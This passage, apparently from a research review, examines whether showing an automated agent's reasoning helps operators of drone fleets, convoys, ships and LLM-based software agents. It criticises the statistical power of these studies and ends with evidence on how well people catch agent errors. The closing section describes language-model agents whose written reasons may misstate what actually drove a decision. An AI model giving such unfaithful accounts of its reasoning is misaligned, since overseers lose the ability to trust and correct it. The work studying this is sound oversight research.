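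The gap in perception scores seems to grow steadily as the messages become longer, from 0.81 to 1.25, but this increase of 0.44 has a standard error of nearly 0.7 and could easily be chance.

The results of Experiment 2 are mixed. Better spatial orientation helped with routes by about the same amount whatever the message contained, which suggests no moderation. An ability gap in comprehension appeared only when RoboLeader explained its reasoning, which fits enhancement. The working-memory gap shrank when the messages included the time, which looks like compensation. Different abilities might work in different ways, but small groups would also produce a mixture like this by chance.

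The result for complacency is plausible, because an explanation can help people catch errors only if they use it, and people inclined to trust automation may not. However, only five people with low complacency potential saw the reason without the time, and the test of moderation was again not significant.

Random assignment also left the groups unequal on this trait. Fifteen of the 20 people who saw only the reasons had high complacency potential, compared with eight of the 20 who saw no reason. This imbalance may have hidden some benefit of explanations in experiment 2, where the three groups accepted similar numbers of bad recommendations. An analysis that adjusted for each person's complacency score could test this.

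### What these experiments could have detected

The forty nonsignificant tests are only limited evidence that ability makes no difference, because each had little power to detect one. With ten high scorers and ten low scorers for each message, a study has an 80% chance of detecting moderation only if the two groups' benefits differ by at least about 1.8 standard deviations. Most realistic differences would be much smaller. The squad robot experiment also found no effect of individual differences, but it had only 15 people per display.

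Splitting participants at the median weakened the tests further. If scores follow a bell curve, a median split reduces a correlation by about a fifth, which loses roughly as much information as discarding more than a third of the participants.

Dividing people into high and low groups can hide an effect of ability, as two results illustrate. In experiment 1, people's actual spatial visualisation scores significantly predicted their comprehension scores, but the comparison of high and low groups found no significant effect. In experiment 2, actual working-memory scores predicted how many bad recommendations people accepted. When Wright and colleagues divided people into high and low groups instead, working memory had no significant effect on correct rejections, although correct rejections and wrong acceptances measure the same decisions.

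Ability may also change how hard a display feels to use. In experiment 1, people with poor spatial orientation reported much more effort than people with good orientation when they saw no reason (a gap of 1.09 standard deviations) or both the reason and the time (1.37). With the reason alone, the gap was only 0.24. A short explanation may have compensated for poor orientation by reducing effort, but the researchers did not report a direct test of whether those gaps differed, so this is only a lead for further research.

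Based on experiment 2, Wright and colleagues suggest that individual differences may matter more than access to an agent's reasoning when operators already have plenty of information. The experiment gives this some support, since traits predicted several outcomes and the messages predicted few. This does not show that different people need different messages. An organisation might have good reason to choose operators with strong spatial orientation and still give them all the same display.

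### Gaming experience and longer explanations

The convoy experiments did not test whether gaming changed the benefit of the messages. Zhou (2023) tested this more directly in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Zhou expected expert gamers to gain from detailed explanations and beginners to do better with short ones, which is the enhancement prediction.

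Forty-two people took part in simulated search and rescue missions. Each controlled a rescuer on a small map while a software agent worked alongside them and sent messages. The team could earn up to 74 points by clearing obstacles and carrying 25 victims to safety. Everyone completed one mission with short explanations and another with more detailed ones, in random order. This is an advantage over the convoy experiments because each person's results can be compared across the two kinds of explanation.

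Zhou classified 14 people as beginners, 16 as intermediate and 12 as experts, and tested whether the effect of detail differed between these groups.

| Outcome | p-value for moderation by expertise |
|---|---|
| Team score | 0.41 |
| Workload | 0.23 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 0.37 |
| Trust | 0.08 |

None of the tests was significant, and more detail did not significantly change any of these outcomes for the participants as a whole. The result for trust might be worth testing again, but trusting the agent more would not necessarily mean using it better.

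Zhou based "expertise" on both how often people said they played games and their score in a three-minute practice mission. Two infrequent players counted as experts because they did exceptionally well in the practice mission. "Expertise" therefore partly reflected skill at this particular task, not just gaming experience. How often people played correlated only weakly (0.20) with their total score across the practice and main missions.

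Participants' stated preferences looked more like enhancement. None of the beginners preferred the agent that gave more detail, while half of the intermediate group and 58% of the experts did. But these figures add up to 15 of 42 people, more than a third, and the thesis elsewhere gives the total as one in six. Twelve of the 28 people who explained their preference also gave reasons unrelated to the agents' explanations, such as one robot seeming to move faster. The preferences are therefore weak evidence about how much detail gamers want.

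The explanations may have had little chance to matter in this task, because people could do much of the rescue work alone and the short messages already contained locations and suggestions. The agent's behaviour also included no deliberate faults or uncertainty, so the experiment did not test whether gamers are better at using an explanation to catch an agent's mistakes.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) provides contrary evidence. In one study, explanations of an AI's status helped people understand its behaviour. In another, people worked with a robot teammate in the game Minecraft, and the paper suggests that experts at the game lost more by attending to the explanations than they gained by understanding the teammate better.

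Zhou summarises the results as better situation awareness for novices and worse performance for experts. This resembles the expertise reversal found in teaching. However, the gain and the loss were in different measures, so the results don't clearly show moderation. Knowing Minecraft well also differs from general gaming experience because it gives a person direct knowledge of the task.

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) predicts that robot operators with better spatial skills or more gaming experience will perform better and report less workload in all three of its conditions, which vary whether two operators share a room and an interface. This prediction is about the overall advantage of ability, not about whether ability changes the effect of sharing a room or an interface.

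*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines whether experts step in closer to the moment a robot fails, and whether novices in particular prefer a robot that asks for help. A request for help is a simple form of transparency, so the second question is closer to whether the benefit of transparency depends on ability. But it is about preference, and novices could prefer such a robot without supervising it any better.

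### Which prediction fits best?

For spatial ability, the results favour different predictions for different displays. The drone comparison favours compensation, because mental rotation seemed to matter less with the summary, but 28 people are too few to establish the stronger claim that the summary equalises people of different ability. The results for the convoy messages slightly favour enhancement for spatial visualisation. For spatial orientation, they do so when the measure is comprehension, but not when it is the choice of route.

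Both leanings could be real. The summary display did some of the operator's visual work, while RoboLeader's messages left the spatial work to the operator and added information to combine with the map. That would fit the idea that the sign of b3 depends on whether a display reduces the operator's work or adds to it, but neither set of experiments is strong enough to confirm its part of that idea.

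The evidence gives less reason to prefer any one prediction for gaming skill. Gaming skill did not correlate with awareness on either drone display, so there was no initial advantage for transparency to remove, as the equalising claim requires. The preferences in Zhou's study are weak evidence for enhancement and the Minecraft results are weak evidence for compensation, but the two studies define expertise differently and neither involved supervising a large group.

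### A study that could test moderation

A better study would randomly assign people to displays and recruit across a wide range of ability, including people who rarely use computers or play games. The main test would use one trait and one outcome, both chosen in advance. Spatial orientation would be a sensible trait for a convoy task.

The analysis should use each person's actual score and allow for the fact that several answers come from the same person. For SA probes, a suitable model is

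log-odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1T + b2A + b3TA + person + question

where T is transparency and A is ability, both coded as in the earlier equation. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The "person" term allows some people to do better than their ability score predicts, and the "question" term allows some probes to be harder than others. The test of moderation is whether b3 differs from zero.

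The number of people a study needs depends on the smallest difference it should be able to detect. In the invented example of compensation, each extra standard deviation of ability reduces the benefit of a display by five percentage points. A study would need about 300 people, each using one display, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction if awareness scores vary as much as they did in the drone comparison.

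If everyone used both displays, about 75 people might be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between people's scores on the two displays. Half would have to start with each display, because people improve with practice. The researchers would also need two equally difficult sets of probes, so that nobody could answer the second set from memory.

A claim that a display equalises performance needs a further test. The researchers should decide beforehand the largest advantage they would treat as negligible, such as two percentage points for each standard deviation of ability, and then check that the whole margin of error for the transparent display lies within that limit. With 150 people using a display like the summary, the margin would extend about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, so the estimate would have to be very close to zero to support the claim.

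The probes should be hard enough that few people get them all right. Researchers should also include an agent that makes mistakes, and analyse hits and correct rejections separately. Otherwise, a display could appear to compensate for low ability by making weaker operators more willing to agree with a mostly reliable agent, even if they caught no more of its errors.

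## Do the findings hold for larger groups, professionals and software agents?

Most of the evidence on transparency comes from studies of students, who usually supervised a few simulated vehicles or used a single automated adviser. Some recent studies have used larger fleets, qualified navigators and pilots, or software agents built on language models, but not all of them test transparency. A study that adds drones to the same display measures how much harder supervision becomes, but researchers must compare different displays to find out whether more information about the drones would help.

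### From five drones to fifteen

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, to supervise a simulated inspection of five buildings. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site, with the drones, their planned paths and the surfaces they had scanned. A flat map and a board listing each drone's status appeared beside it. The drones flew themselves, but the pilot had to deal with lost GPS signals and collision warnings, relaunch drones after charging, and redirect them to surfaces that still needed inspecting. Each pilot completed seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots.

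The researchers froze each mission three times and hid the display, so pilots had to answer questions from memory about progress on the buildings and the state of the drones. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1. The Bedford workload scale runs from 1 to 10, and a higher rating means less spare mental capacity.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
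| Mission: comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission: projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drones: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drones: comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drones: projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload (Bedford) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |

Pilots' average awareness of the drones fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, then barely changed as more were added. Xu, Garcia and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10 drones, but most of the drop in pilots' safety awareness had already happened by that point. Most of the professionals considered 5 drones realistic for actual flights. One said that 10 would be "pushing it" and that he would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

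Perception of the mission improved with more drones, which the researchers attribute to the display of scanned surfaces. The question used to measure it may also have become easier. Participants had to say which buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" would often be close to the right answer.

The limited number of inspection points also partly explains the fall in output per drone. The mission had only 532 points, so if each point counted once, 15 drones could average at most 35.5 each, which is below the 38.2 per drone that pilots achieved with 10. The fleet of 15 covered about nine-tenths of the points, so some of its drones were probably running out of points to inspect.

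In the FleetScape study, GPS failures increased in proportion to the number of drones, so pilots with larger fleets also faced more emergencies. Xu, Yu and colleagues, by contrast, kept the amount of work the same and found that handling two agents at once increased workload. With 15 drones, the FleetScape pilots mostly left the autopilot alone and responded to alerts, whereas with five they had time to improve the routes. The averages are imprecise because the study had only six pilots. All six used the same display, so the study shows the demands of supervision but does not test whether transparency reduces them.

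The researchers also estimated that one person could manage 10.6 drones, based on how long a drone could work unattended and how long each intervention took. They call this an upper bound because radio delays, poor video and greater risk would make real interventions slower.

Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that they could monitor and control each group as a unit. This resembles the summary display for collectives, where operators supervised 800 drones in four groups. But 15 inspection drones can raise 15 separate alarms. The number of drones is therefore a poor guide to whether a finding about one fleet applies to another, and the number of things that might separately need the operator's attention is probably a better one.

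### Where pilots look

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, measured awareness more narrowly, as whether pilots knew where their drones were. Five military helicopter pilots in a simulated cockpit assigned tasks to a growing number of drones, from one to seven. The pilots occasionally received an instruction to look at a particular drone, and eye tracking recorded how long they took to find it.

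The median time to find a drone was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots began to lose track of the drones when they had more than two. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and pilots found a drone almost as quickly among four as among two. The number of drones also rose during the session, so practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty.

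The eye movements showed that when pilots looked at the wrong object first, it tended to be one they had dealt with recently. A display might counter this by drawing attention to drones the operator has neglected, but this study did not compare displays.

### Navigators and a ship that steers itself

The most relevant direct test with professionals comes from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. They judged 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The four levels of transparency differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

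More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. Stowers and colleagues found a similar trade-off between performance and speed among students. A delay matters more on a ship approaching another vessel than in a task that pauses until the operator responds, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short.

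Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed understanding, however transparent the display was. But transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on comprehension (level 2). This is encouraging for operators with a lot to follow, though part of the result may arise because comprehension included understanding the system's reasoning, which the more transparent displays showed directly.

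The design process may also have helped. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developed the display in workshops with five. A display designed without this work might not have helped as much.

The experiment involved one system on one ship, so it doesn't show whether a navigator could supervise several ships this way. Interpreting a system's plan is also different from refusing a bad one. A future study could test navigators on a task like the one in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, where a collision-avoidance aid advised 56 psychology students and was wrong on eight of its 32 recommendations to turn.

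A second study of ship collision avoidance had less consistent results. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that adding layers of information did not improve awareness at every level. Participants preferred the layers that supported prediction, but the researchers also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. As in the first convoy experiment, awareness scores alone would not reveal this tendency.

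### Army aviators and an unhelpful panel

Extra information may not help even experienced professionals. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. The aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. An automated aid could take over any of these jobs when it estimated that the aviator's workload was too high.

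The plain display had only switches showing which jobs the aid was doing. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds at which the aid would step in or hand a job back, and some controls over how it decided. Every aviator used both displays. In some sessions the aid took over by itself, and in others it suggested taking over and the aviator decided.

With the panel, aviators scored lower on comprehension and projection, managed their combined tasks less efficiently and monitored the warning lights less well. Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload, but their combined workload measure included task performance. NASA-TLX ratings, workload ratings given during the task and pupil size did not differ significantly between the displays. The evidence that the panel hurt performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that aviators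 felt more burdened.

The panel's content may explain why the aviators did worse with more information and the navigators did better. The navigators saw where the ship would go and why, which was what they had to judge. The aviators were shown when the aid would switch on, which did not help them balance the fuel or answer the radio and gave them one more thing to watch. Neither study compared professionals with beginners on the same displays, so the results cannot show whether expertise changes the benefit of transparency.

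### What people want to see from software agents

A software agent built on a language model, a program trained to generate text, can search files, write code or send messages in response to a written request. Several agents can also divide a job between them, and the operator may not watch any of this happen. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that software developers who used coding agents began overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning its work, then continued as they checked what it did. According to the summary in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these developers did little real-time monitoring and mostly reviewed work afterwards.

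An operator reviewing a finished job has more time than the 15 seconds allowed in the convoy task. But a mistake may already have had consequences by then, for example if the agent has posted a message to the wrong people.

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five worked in areas such as design or product management. The participants wanted different things from transparency. One developer wanted to know what each agent knew at every moment, because an error could enter there. Another wanted a log of what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had chosen and why, and how they had interacted. Others thought ordinary users needed a summary, or a clear statement of what the system could not do.

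Participants also disagreed about the form of the display. One suggested a scrollable group chat for agents that converse, and a diagram for agents that follow a business process. Another objected that the interface need not be a chat just because the agents talk to each other. The "catch-22" in the title is that people need transparency to trust a system in the long run, but may not ask for it until the system has proved useful. These interviews are good evidence of what builders look for when something breaks, but they do not show whether any of these displays helps people find errors.

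Logs of each agent's work may also not be enough for a team. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that agents' outputs can each be valid but conflict when combined. They also note that agents may add more agents after testing, and that delegation between agents leaves less time to intervene. In their review of 240 testing practices, they identify human supervision as a problem but leave assessing it to future research.

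### Can people find the errors?

Wu and colleagues ran a controlled test with 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly. Participants reviewed office jobs that an agent had finished, using a chat window that showed the request, a checklist of completed steps and the result. In one condition, they could also open a graph of the agent's work, with a box for each step and lines showing how information passed between steps. Clicking on a box showed that step's inputs and outputs. Each participant tried both conditions, with different jobs in each.

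Each job contained an error, either in the agent's work or in the written request. The table shows how often participants correctly judged that the job had not been done properly.

| Job and error | Chat only | Chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs: the agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news: the request mixed up where to send relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
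| Listing books: the request left out the separate list of non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Processing reviews: the agent added old reviews as well as new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All jobs | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The overall improvement was statistically significant. The graph seemed to help most when the error changed the structure of the work. In the book job, for instance, the graph showed branches for two lists instead of three. It did little to reveal that a place in a CV was fictional, because the steps looked normal.

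Because every job was faulty, someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion, as measures of hits and correct rejections can. Some evidence favours better judgement. Participants with the graph answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, compared with 57% without it, and many who found the news and book errors said the graph had helped. But the size of the benefit remains uncertain without correct jobs for comparison.

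*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's plan for a writing task. It included both correct and faulty work, and measured both missed errors and needless doubts. Participants tended to judge faulty work more accurately than correct work, which suggests that needless doubt can be a common mistake in such tasks. An experiment with only faulty work would count that doubt as success.

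*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps alongside summaries, people missed small errors that had important effects. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Greater confidence could do harm if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

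Evidence about expertise is limited. In Wu's study, six of the seven participants who had recently built or edited automated workflows preferred to adapt the graph for a similar job, compared with three of the other 13. Wu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it shows which tool people preferred for a new job, not who found more errors in the old one. Participants also reviewed one agent's work at a time, so the study doesn't test one person supervising a team of agents.

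### When the stated reason is not the real one

In the vehicle experiments, the researchers knew how the agent reached its recommendation, so they could show that calculation on the screen, even when it contained an error. But the reasoning a language model writes may leave out or misstate what determined its answer.

Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant and writes that she lacks management experience. The operator can check her CV and decide whether this is true and whether it is a good reason. The explanation helps the operator judge the rejection even if something else, such as the layout of her CV, led to it. But in that case, the explanation is a poor guide to the agent's next decision. An operator who believes it will expect an applicant with management experience to get through, and may not think to check whether layout matters.

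Asking people whether an explanation helped cannot detect this problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Participants could say yes because the explanation seemed helpful, even if the reasoning had little to do with the AI's answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into written chains of reasoning and found that people often failed to notice them, especially when a step was missing. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

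A display for software agents should therefore keep the agent's stated reasons separate from the record of what it did, so that the operator can compare them. In Wu and colleagues' review-processing job, the graph showed that the agent had read the existing reviews but had not used them to filter out old ones. If the agent had written that it checked for duplicates, the graph would have given the operator grounds to doubt it. But a record of steps might not reveal that a CV's layout had influenced a decision.
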